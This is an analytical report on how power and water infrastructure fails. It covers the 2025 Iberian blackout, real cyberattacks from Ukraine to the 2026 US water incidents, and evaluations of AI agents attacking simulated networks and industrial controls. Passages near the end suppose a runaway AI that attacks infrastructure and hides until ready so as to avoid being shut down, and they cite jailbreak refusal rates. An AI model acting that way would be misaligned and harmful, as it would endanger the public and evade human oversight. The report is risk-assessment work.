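The best-documented recent cascade is the blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut off more than 50 million people. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published its final report on the blackout in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes it as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first large blackout to involve a chain of disconnections driven by excessive voltage.

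Electrical equipment needs voltage to stay within a certain range. Grid operators control voltage partly with reactive power, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Power stations and large coils called shunt reactors can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Lines that carry little electricity tend to raise the voltage.

Shortly after noon, power began to swing across the grid. Spanish and French operators stopped the swings by reducing exports and switching on more lines, but this left many lines lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the voltage seemed to have settled by 12:32.

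Then large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Under Spanish rules, these plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less just when the grid needed them to absorb more. Some rooftop solar panels also switched off automatically because of the high voltage, and grid operators could not see or control them.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the timing of the main disconnections:

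| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada disconnect, removing 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The last connection, a direct-current line to France, stopped exporting power three seconds later.

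Each plant that disconnected stopped helping to control the voltage, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. By the time the collapse could no longer be stopped, Spain had lost about 2,500 megawatts of generation, only about a tenth of the country's demand, which Digital Substation reports as 25,638 megawatts. Portugal lost another 5,900 megawatts of demand, although none of its generators had disconnected before the final seconds.

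Automatic defences cut off groups of customers, which is the right response when generators can't meet demand. But the danger this time was high voltage, which they could not stop. The experts' simulations suggest that more heavy rotating machinery, which steadies a grid's frequency, would not have kept Spain's grid synchronised with the rest of Europe's either. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

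At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, partly because operators had disconnected some reactors during the earlier swings. Operators had to decide to reconnect them and then do so manually, and there was no time. Some power plants were also set to disconnect too readily. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) notes that when the Granada transformer tripped, the main grid beside it was at 417.9 kilovolts, within the normal range.

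Responsibility is disputed. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, stressed in its June report that its safety calculations assumed power plants would meet their obligations. The European panel found that some had not, but it also criticised the slow manual switching and Spain's unusually high voltage limits. The panel had no mandate to decide who was liable.

A Spanish government committee ruled out a cyberattack as the cause of the blackout after examining hundreds of gigabytes of data from control centres and power plants, according to Enlit World. APD's *Blackout of 28-A* (2026) reports that all the known technical investigations reached the same conclusion.

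The blackout is direct evidence of how a modern grid fails, but only indirect evidence of what an attacker could do. The cascade spread within the power system and did not need failures to pass back and forth between power and computers, as Buldyrev and colleagues described. As in their model, though, a system that looked nearly normal collapsed after a modest loss. The cascade also moved too fast for any person to intervene, so a government that relies on staff to take over from failing computers cannot count on them during the first minute.

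### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to run pumps, fans and control equipment before they can generate any, and they normally take it from the grid. If a neighbouring grid is still working, engineers can use it to bring power back line by line. Otherwise they have to restart the grid without outside power, which is called a black start.

A black start begins at a station that can start without power from the grid, often a hydroelectric plant, where a battery or small diesel generator can open the water gates. Engineers connect the plant to a nearby line and then to a few customers. From then on, supply has to match demand almost exactly. If they connect a whole town at once, the generator may slow down and trip. If they energise a long line with too few customers on it, the voltage may rise too high.

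The plant and its customers form a small, separate grid called an island. Engineers use it to start other power stations and gradually add customers. When two islands are stable, they bring the islands' alternating currents into step and join them. A mistake can shut down one or both islands, and the crews then have to begin again.

Spain's Hernani substation, near the French border, received power from France at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, according to Red Eléctrica. Morocco supplied power from the south. Meanwhile, other crews attempted black starts, and eight islands were running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. Several attempts failed, including those in Galicia, eastern Asturias and Andalusia, and engineers had to restore power there from neighbouring areas.

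Portugal began by restarting two power plants without outside electricity, known as a black start, and reconnected to Spain's grid at 18:36. Its main grid was fully restored at 00:22, and Spain's at about 04:00. By 07:00 Red Eléctrica was again supplying 99.95% of demand. ENTSO-E congratulated the Spanish and Portuguese grid operators on the rapid recovery.

Communication failures did slow the work at this stage. The main grid operators could still talk to each other, but voice systems failed at some local electricity companies and power plants. Similarly, Korkali and colleagues point out that communication failures prolonged Italy's September 2003 blackout without making it spread further.

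Conditions for the restart were favourable. It was a mild spring day, France was ready to help, and nobody was trying to stop the engineers. The speed of the recovery also suggests that little essential equipment had been damaged. In a full-scale conflict, France might have no power to spare, and crews would then have to depend on black starts of the kind that failed in several Spanish regions. Recovery could therefore take longer than sixteen hours.

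### Deaths and losses in real outages

In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment in Texas as people were turning up their heating. The grid operator cut off customers to prevent a total collapse, which it later said had been less than five minutes away. More than 4.5 million customers lost power, according to *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (Nazari, Varmazyari and colleagues, 2025). A customer is usually a household or business, so many more people than that lost power.

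The Texas health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two thirds of them from exposure to cold. Some people died of carbon monoxide poisoning, a common danger when families heat their homes with car engines or charcoal. The official count probably missed people whose death certificates did not mention the storm. BuzzFeed News estimated the total at about 700, with a range of 426 to 978, by comparing deaths that week with the number normally expected. Neither the official count nor this estimate separates the effects of the power cuts from those of the cold and icy roads.

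Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and some communities had no electricity for months. Nazari and colleagues cite an estimate of 2,975 excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number. That is roughly one in 1,100 of the island's population of about 3.3 million. The storm caused some of those deaths directly. Ships and aircraft brought in food, fuel and generators from the mainland United States throughout the period.

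Outside help was available in these cases, so they give a rough minimum for the harm a long outage might do. They don't show how quickly deaths would rise without that help. The German parliamentary study predicted disaster in the health system within a week without outside supplies, and no recent outage in a rich country has tested that prediction nationwide.

The financial losses are also uncertain. Storm-related power cuts cost the US economy $20 billion to $55 billion a year, according to estimates cited by Nazari and colleagues. Spain's main employers' federation initially put the cost of the April 2025 blackout at about €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of the country's annual output. That is a little over a third of one day's production, which seems plausible for an outage that began at lunchtime. Factories and shops can recover some of the lost business later, but fewer could do so after a longer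 outage.

### Estimates for a much longer outage

*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's and researchers at the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario in which attackers damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leave 93 million people without power. Some get it back within a day, while others wait for weeks. The estimated loss to the US economy is $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most severe version.

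Most of that money is lost through interrupted business and disrupted supplies, and much less through damaged equipment. The researchers expected deaths to rise as health and safety systems failed, but did not estimate how many. They described the attack as improbable but technologically possible. They designed the scenario to help insurers work out what they might have to pay, so its details are more useful for estimating costs than for judging how easily someone could damage 50 generators.

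A far more alarming figure comes from a July 2008 hearing of the House Armed Services Committee. It was about a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which could damage electrical equipment over a huge area with an electromagnetic pulse. Representative Roscoe Bartlett mentioned a forthcoming novel in which most Americans die within a year. William Graham, who chaired a commission Congress had created to study the threat, replied that a death rate of about 90% was in the correct range.

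Graham reasoned that without modern infrastructure, a mainly rural US economy might support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time of the hearing and close to the number who lived in the country in 1860. But this is a comparison with the past, and no one at the hearing presented a model of how the deaths would occur. The estimate depends on almost nothing being repaired for a year, other countries sending little help, and people being unable to ration or move enough of the food already in storage.

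Americans in 1860 had horses, wells and farming skills, and most lived near their food. Today's cities would run out of clean water long before the country could return to older methods. A year without any electricity across the United States might well kill a very large share of its people. But the 90% figure is a guess about the worst case and shouldn't be treated as the expected result of a cyberattack. An attack on software would leave many generators, vehicles and wells intact, and engineers would spend the year trying to use them.

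*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) examines what would happen to crops if the whole world lost its electrical infrastructure, whether through a solar storm, nuclear explosions, a pandemic or cyberattacks. Modern farms depend on fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and the factories that make these need power. The researchers used statistics on existing farms to estimate how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat vary with such supplies.

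Yields would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers rationed their remaining stocks, and by 35% to 48% after the stocks ran out. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75%. Most African countries would lose much less, since many of their farmers use little machinery or manufactured fertiliser.

Halving the harvest would not necessarily halve the number of people who could eat. In normal years, animals eat more than a third of the calories in the world's crops, and people could eat much of that grain instead. But the study covers only what grows in the fields, not whether anyone could harvest, store and transport it without electricity. Cities might starve while grain rotted a few hundred kilometres away. The study also assumes a worldwide loss of infrastructure lasting more than a year, which is far beyond anything an attacker has achieved.

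### Catastrophe and extinction

Some researchers define a global catastrophe as a disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, which would now be more than 800 million people. Extinction means that everyone dies, including people on remote islands and those who grow their own food. Even a catastrophe that killed 90% of humanity would leave about 800 million people alive, not far below the roughly one billion who lived without electric grids in 1800.

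When infrastructure fails, the people who depend on it most suffer the most harm. Someone in a high-rise flat may lose water within hours, while a subsistence farmer with a well might notice little at first. Both could later suffer from disease, violence or the loss of medicines. But as people die, the survivors are increasingly those who can live without the grid, so the same failure becomes less likely to kill them.

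A loss of infrastructure would lead to extinction only if something else also killed these survivors, such as an engineered disease or machines able to hunt people down. A permanent collapse, in which people survive but never rebuild, needs fewer extra assumptions, though they would still have books, tools and plenty of salvageable metal to rebuild with.

An AI adversary would also depend on digital infrastructure. If it destroyed the grids and factories that people need, it would soon lose its own electricity and replacement chips, unless it had already secured supplies that no longer depended on people.

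## What have real cyberattacks on infrastructure done, and what limited them?

Hackers have cut off electricity, halted a fuel pipeline and made water mains lose pressure, but none of these attacks caused outages nearly as long as those in the scenarios above. The largest blackout on record from a cyberattack lasted six hours. People directed all of the attacks in this section, so the record shows what human attackers chose to attempt and what they achieved.

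### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers disconnected about 30 substations run by three Ukrainian electricity companies, and some 230,000 people lost power. The hackers also flooded the companies' telephone lines with calls. Ninety minutes later they tried to delete the data on the computers that staff needed for the repair. Employees restored the power within six hours by switching to manual control, though the companies' control centres were still not fully working two months later. The blackout affected less than 1% of Ukraine's population, as Lennart Maschmeyer noted in *The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 article on why cyber operations tend to disappoint the states that launch them.

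Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, hackers cut off a substation near Kyiv that was carrying about 200 megawatts. Western governments blame the attack on Sandworm, a hacking team in Russian military intelligence. The grid company had learned from an attack the year before and restored power in 75 minutes, again by manual control.

The second attack could have been much worse. Sandworm had spent an extra year preparing software that could disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before a fault damages it. But the hackers had overlooked a quirk in how the relays read network addresses, so the commands never reached them.

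### NotPetya, Colonial Pipeline and Viasat

Sandworm did far more economic damage in 2017 with NotPetya, a program that spread between computers by itself and permanently destroyed their data. The group hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, and activated it on 27 June. One security expert in Ukraine estimated that it disabled 500,000 computers there. Maschmeyer cites an estimate that the attack cut Ukraine's economic output for the year by about 0.5%.

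NotPetya also reached 65 countries, and its victims included Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company. The White House later put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, which took about ten days. A power cut had taken Maersk's office in Ghana offline before the attack, which preserved the only surviving copy of a directory that the company needed for the rebuild. Without that copy, the rebuild would have taken longer.

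In May 2021, a criminal group called DarkSide attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The group infected the company's office computers with ransomware, software that locks up data until the victim pays. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Investigators found no sign that the criminals had reached the computers that run it. The company restarted the pipeline five days later, after paying a ransom of about $4.4 million. Thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel in the meantime, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

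On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the US company Viasat. Western governments blamed Russia. The satellite was undamaged, but the modems needed repair or replacement, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 new ones over the following weeks. In Germany, 5,800 wind turbines lost the link that engineers used to monitor them, but they kept generating power because their automatic controls did not need the link.

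### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of frost and snowstorms, attackers wrecked control and communications equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites. The sites lost contact with the grid operators but kept producing electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. The attackers had enough access to put generation at risk too, but CERT Polska concluded that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all the sites had stopped.

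On the same day, the attackers tried to destroy the data at a large combined heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. Suspicious activity in the plant's network went back to March, and the attackers had gained privileges that let them reach almost any computer. Security software recognised the destructive program when it started and blocked it.

The intruders got further at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. At about seven in the morning, a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down, but no customers lost heat. Maintenance was under way, and the operators at first blamed a contractor's mistake, The Record reported. The operators began restoring the plant at about 7:30, while the intruders were still active in its network, according to The Hacker News (2026).

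The public learned of the stopped turbine more than seven months later, from CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). In January the Polish government (2026) had announced that there was no blackout "or other negative consequences". If trained operators can mistake an attack for a contractor's error, the public record of attacks is probably incomplete.

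Attribution was also difficult. CERT Polska tied the attackers' equipment to a group that analysts link to the FSB, Russia's security service. The Hacker News reported that the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed with moderate confidence to a different group. The formal attribution in July 2026 was to the FSB, but CERT Polska has not said who attacked the smaller plant.

### The attacks on American water systems in 2026

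The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026. In April, US agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting programmable logic controllers in several sectors, partly by falsifying what operators saw on their screens. FBI, CISA and other agencies' *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) is the text of that warning, which they updated on 22 July. (CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency.)

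Within days, a much larger wave of attacks reached small-town water systems. On 26 and 27 July, intruders targeted more than 30 systems in Minnesota, including Plymouth's (see McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*, 2026). Attacks followed in Michigan, Georgia, South Dakota and New Jersey. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents by 30 July, and in at least 12 a week later, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026). CISA eventually counted more than 100 exposed water systems targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). That figure includes attempts as well as disruptions.

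The controllers were connected directly to the internet, most often through a cellular modem, so the intruders did not have to get past the layers of separation that engineers recommend between office and plant networks. CISA (2026) warned that contractors and suppliers had installed some of these modems without anyone recording them, so even a careful utility could overlook one. It also urged utilities to switch on password protection and replace default passwords, which suggests that some controllers lacked these precautions.

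Once inside, the intruders changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which locked out the staff. At least one organisation also found that someone had altered the controllers' programs at several sites. The FBI and Environmental Protection Agency's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists flooding and loss of pressure among the effects. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, so utilities tell customers to boil their water as a precaution.

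The harm varied a good deal from town to town. If a controller only reported the water level, staff lost that reading but the pump kept working. If it ran the pump, the harm depended largely on whether staff could run the pump by hand. Some utilities issued boil-water notices and ran their equipment manually for an extended period. Minnesota issued none, and state officials found that the attacks had not affected drinking water quality, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026).

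The FBI and EPA noticed that several of the waterworks attacked had similar networks, set up by outside contractors. A method that worked against one could work against the contractor's other customers, so an attacker might not need a new method for each waterworks. A regional installer can become a shared point of failure, much as the Ukrainian accounting program did.

Officials suspected hackers backed by Iran, although the FBI and EPA named no culprit in their 30 July notice. President Trump dismissed the suspicion and blamed Minnesota's leaders, while Governor Tim Walz pointed to federal cuts in cybersecurity staff (KPRC AM 950, *Water Systems In Five More States Hit By Cyberattacks*, 2026). *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) treats the attacks as Iranian and "months in the making". The timing and the resemblance to the earlier attacks fit that view,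 though another group could have copied the method.

Federal agencies did not mention AI in their warnings of 30 July, and the method was simple enough for people to use without it. But in August, federal agencies warned that attackers were using an AI-written script against a different manufacturer's controllers.

### A British power plant

A small British power plant was out of action for four days in July 2026 after a cyberattack. The Telegraph first reported the attack and attributed it to hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. The government confirmed the incident but has not blamed anyone, named the plant or explained how the attackers got in. The Financial Times described it as a peaker plant, which runs for short periods when the grid needs extra power.

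The energy department told the Irish Times (2026) that there was never a risk to the wider energy system. That is easy to believe, since other plants could make up for the output of one this size. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks had only medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the American attacks.

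The plant was so small that its operator had no legal duty to report cyberattacks. The public might never have heard about this one without the newspaper story, and similar attacks may have gone unreported. After the story appeared, ministers briefed the heads of energy companies on how to protect their sites, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*.

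### Chinese access to American networks

Some intruders break into infrastructure networks without disrupting anything. In May 2023, Microsoft and the governments of five English-speaking countries exposed a Chinese state hacking group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. It had broken into infrastructure networks in the United States and in Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. In February 2024, US agencies reported that its victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and that it had kept access to some of them for at least five years. It spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts.

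The agencies concluded with high confidence that this was pre-positioning for a crisis or war with the United States, such as one over Taiwan. They based this partly on the choice of targets, since a small town's water company has few secrets a foreign government would want. The group's behaviour also did not fit ordinary spying. It gathered information about operational technology, and it was hard to notice because it mostly used stolen accounts and programs already on the computers.

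China denies any involvement. The agencies' inference about the purpose of the break-ins seems sound to most Western specialists, but access to a network can have several uses, and a military may prepare an attack that its leaders never order. Most of the known break-ins were in office networks, so the group would still have had to reach the control computers and learn to use them. It is unclear how often it had done so.

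Intruders also have to maintain their hidden access, which they can lose if a utility replaces a computer, changes a password or discovers them. In December 2023 the FBI, acting on a court order, removed Volt Typhoon's software from hundreds of small routers that the group had been using to disguise its traffic. The group later began rebuilding its network of routers. No one has publicly tied Volt Typhoon to a disruption of any American service, so the case is good evidence of preparation but not of how well an attack would work.

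### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's explanation for such modest results starts from the fact that hackers work through other people's computers. If the owner finds them too early, the owner can delete their software and close the way in. So they have to find a weakness, learn how the system works and take control of it, all without attracting attention. Maschmeyer argues that this creates a trade-off between three things:

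- **Speed**, the time from the start of preparations until the attack takes effect.
- **Intensity**, how severe the effects are and how many targets they reach.
- **Control**, how well the attackers command the target system and the effects they produce through it.

Attackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. Reaching more systems gives more people a chance to notice the attack. Keeping the effects precise takes longer and usually means choosing fewer targets. Stuxnet, the carefully aimed program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and came to light in 2010, took about five years to develop. On this argument, attackers can maximize at most two of speed, reach and precision.

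Maschmeyer tested the idea on five Russian operations against Ukraine:

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Where control failed or held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election computers, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Disruption for up to 20 hours | Staff restored backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power | Staff switched to manual control |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | A substation near Kyiv cut off | Commands meant to cause damage failed |
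| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | It spread around the world |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets hit | It stayed contained |

The last two operations are the best comparison because they used largely the same code. For BadRabbit, Sandworm made the damage reversible and removed the automatic spreading. Preparation took twice as long, and the number of victims fell from hundreds of thousands to a couple of hundred.

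Five operations against one country are a small sample, and Maschmeyer rated their success himself. The trade-off also assumes a given level of skill and effort, so a larger or better team might improve on all three at once. Maschmeyer allows for rare cases in which hackers are both exceptionally skilled and lucky. In a 2022 reply to a critic, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, he added that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. For example, a government that suddenly needs to win a war can't wait 31 months for an operation.

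Any attacker, human or AI, needs secrecy before a strike, but its need for control depends more on what it wants. Russia had reasons to regret that NotPetya spread so far, since the malware hit a Russian state company and brought American sanctions. An attacker that did not care whom it harmed, such as a runaway AI weapon, could give up control in exchange for speed and scale. NotPetya suggests how damaging that could be, although it destroyed data and left physical machinery intact.

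### The plant, the equipment and the people

Breaking into a network is only part of attacking a power station. After Sandworm gained access to the Ukrainian companies' control systems, it spent another fourteen months learning to operate them. Mueller told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it successfully.

The American water attacks needed far less study, because an attacker can change a controller's password without understanding the pump it runs. The need to understand the plant is therefore a better safeguard against lasting damage than against a stoppage. An AI would need the same knowledge but may acquire it sooner, since the months it takes now depend on how fast people read and experiment.

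Variety in equipment also slows attackers down. At the Polish wind and solar sites, the attackers used different methods against different makes of device. Where an operator's computer had a different password from the one they knew, they failed to get in and the computer survived. Dragos judged that the most destructive method prepared for the Kyiv attack "would be very difficult to do at scale". This protection applies to AI attackers as well as human ones, although an attacker with more people or AI agents could prepare for more kinds of equipment. Utilities also lose some of this protection when they buy the same controllers from the same contractor.

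Manual control ended both Ukrainian blackouts and kept many American waterworks running. It works equally well against a person or an AI, as long as the machinery is intact and enough people know how to use it. The Ukrainian companies were lucky to have Soviet-era equipment that staff could still operate by hand. They also had only about 30 substations to restore in 2015, and a company with ten times as many to restore might have had to leave most of them dark for a day or more. After NotPetya, there was often no manual fallback because the data were gone.

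Fear of retaliation is the limit that depends most on the attackers being human. After NotPetya, the United States imposed sanctions on the leadership of Russian military intelligence and later indicted six of its officers. Criminals worry about governments too. DarkSide responded to the petrol shortages by announcing that it only wanted money and would vet its targets more carefully, and within days it said it was closing down. An AI that no one commands can't be deterred in this way. It might still avoid attention if discovery would get it shut down, but that would be a reason to hide until it was ready, not necessarily to hold back afterwards.

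### Could the attackers have done worse?

Attackers may have done only modest damage because they mostly didn't try to do serious harm, rather than because they tried and found it difficult for the reasons above. On this view, states wanted to spy, make a threat or keep their best methods for a war, and criminals wanted to be paid. The strongest example is Volt Typhoon, which spent years inside networks without disrupting anything.

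Maschmeyer considers two versions of this objection. Some analysts think Russia attacked the Ukrainian grid to send a message, but they disagree about what the message was and whether it was meant for Ukraine or the United States. Others think Sandworm was testing its methods. Maschmeyer finds it implausible that a group would spend years on a capability and then expose it just to test it, giving future victims a chance to fix the weaknesses it exploited. He argues that even if Russia's aims were limited, the trade-offs would still have limited what it could do.

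Several attacks also failed even though the attackers were plainly trying to cause harm. Sandworm had prepared to disable the relays near Kyiv and failed only because of its own mistake. At the large Polish plant, the attackers launched a program to destroy the plant's data, but security software stopped it.

The war in Ukraine since 2022 is a harder test of the restraint argument, because Russia has had little reason to spare the country's infrastructure. In October 2022 the Russian hacking group Sandworm caused another power cut during a wave of missile strikes, and in December 2023 Russian hackers shut down Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million customers, for several days. But Ukraine kept functioning, and missiles and drones have done far more harm to its grid than hacking has.

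So restraint probably explains much of why China and Russia haven't done more damage in the United States, where they would risk a war between nuclear powers, but it can't explain why cyberattacks on Ukraine didn't do more. Ukraine had years of practice at repelling these attacks and help from foreign governments and technology companies, so another country might have fared worse. Russia could also destroy a substation with missiles more quickly than it could learn to operate one, which took months. An attacker without missiles would have more reason to put its effort into cyberattacks.

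## How well can AI systems carry out such attacks?

In tests, the best AI agents of late 2026 can take over a simulated company network without human help, in a day or two and for a few hundred dollars. In laboratories they have also broken into industrial control systems and moved real equipment. There is much less evidence about whether they could hide from an alert security team or do damage that takes months to repair.

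### Two simulated companies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent can attack without harming anyone. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

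The agent started with access to the network, so the test left out the initial break-in. Nobody was defending the network, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, vulnerable networks that it could already reach.

Within weeks the same model was succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone, measured roughly by how long a skilled person would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth per year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5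 then substantially exceeded both trends, though it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun.

AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months building one called Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. The test is set in an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its office, management and research computers in separate groups. Its administrators use dedicated workstations, and security software monitors each computer for suspicious programs. The agent has to gain administrative control of the research computers without any hints.

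| Published | Simulated company | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

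GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

How the models succeeded may matter as much as their speed. In earlier ranges, they looked for weaknesses that the designers had planted. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models in Zero Energy formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. An agent that can do original research depends less on its target having a well-known flaw.

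### How far the results apply to real companies

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than AISI had intended or than a well-run company would be. The most serious was a mistake in the network's setup that let the agents skip a whole stage of the attack, because they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. AISI would have to repeat the test without the mistake to find out how much it helped the agents. One of Windows' built-in protections was also off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

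Other differences could make a real attack easier or harder than the test. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, which most companies rely on. It also has no employees who might notice a strange login or fall for a fraudulent email, and none of the forgotten accounts and obsolete machines that real organisations accumulate. A town's waterworks may well be an easier target than the imaginary company. AISI also noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

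The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. Jailbreaks are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve. A persistent attacker can keep trying, but each attempt gives the company a chance to notice and restrict the account.

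These safeguards offer no protection against open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Decoder reported that in AISI's tests on The Last Ones, the best open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones. If the same gap applied to Zero Energy, an open model would solve it around the middle of 2027, though this is only a rough extrapolation. AISI cautioned that its results did not show whether open models would repeat the more recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

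The absence of a security team is probably the most important gap. Zero Energy had software that could block some attacks automatically, but nobody was watching for intruders or trying to remove them. There is some evidence that current models are relatively weak at hiding. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol short tasks in several categories. The newer model scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%, but the two models scored 52% and 51% at evasion.

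But real organisations do not always have an alert security team. CISA had teams of its own hackers break into two critical infrastructure organisations, and both teams gained control of a whole network domain. Only one organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few to estimate a rate, but small utilities usually have fewer security staff than the kind of company Zero Energy represents.

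AISI's results seem to conflict with Irregular's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, probably because the two groups set different standards. Zero Energy follows many good practices, but it is a whole network with many possible routes through it, and the agents needed only one. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is closer to a test of the second condition, and success there is weak evidence that a model could break any particular well-protected product.

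### From the office network to the machinery

AISI also has a simulated industrial plant, Cooling Tower, which takes seven steps to complete. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026. The model got stuck in the plant's office network, so the result is little evidence of how well it could handle operational technology. In May it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, Help Net Security reported. GPT-6.2 Astra is much better at breaking into office networks, so it would probably do better on Cooling Tower. Its success in Zero Energy is not direct evidence of this, because Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment.

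Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, tested AI models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reported in October that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They worked out how unfamiliar industrial systems were arranged and changed their approach when something blocked them. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, reported that in one case the models took just over 16 minutes to get from a foothold at the edge of the network to the control network.

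This is the best evidence so far that AI agents can get from computers to machinery. But Booz Allen, a contractor that sells cybersecurity services, ran the test in its own laboratory. Moving a piece of equipment is also much easier than wrecking it, and a real plant would have protective devices and operators who might hear that something was wrong.

A smaller experiment shows what can go wrong for the attacker. Researchers at the security company Forescout asked Claude to adapt a working attack on one programmable logic controller to a different controller model from the same manufacturer. They succeeded after some hours, at a cost of hundreds of dollars, but the process eventually left the device unusable, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*.

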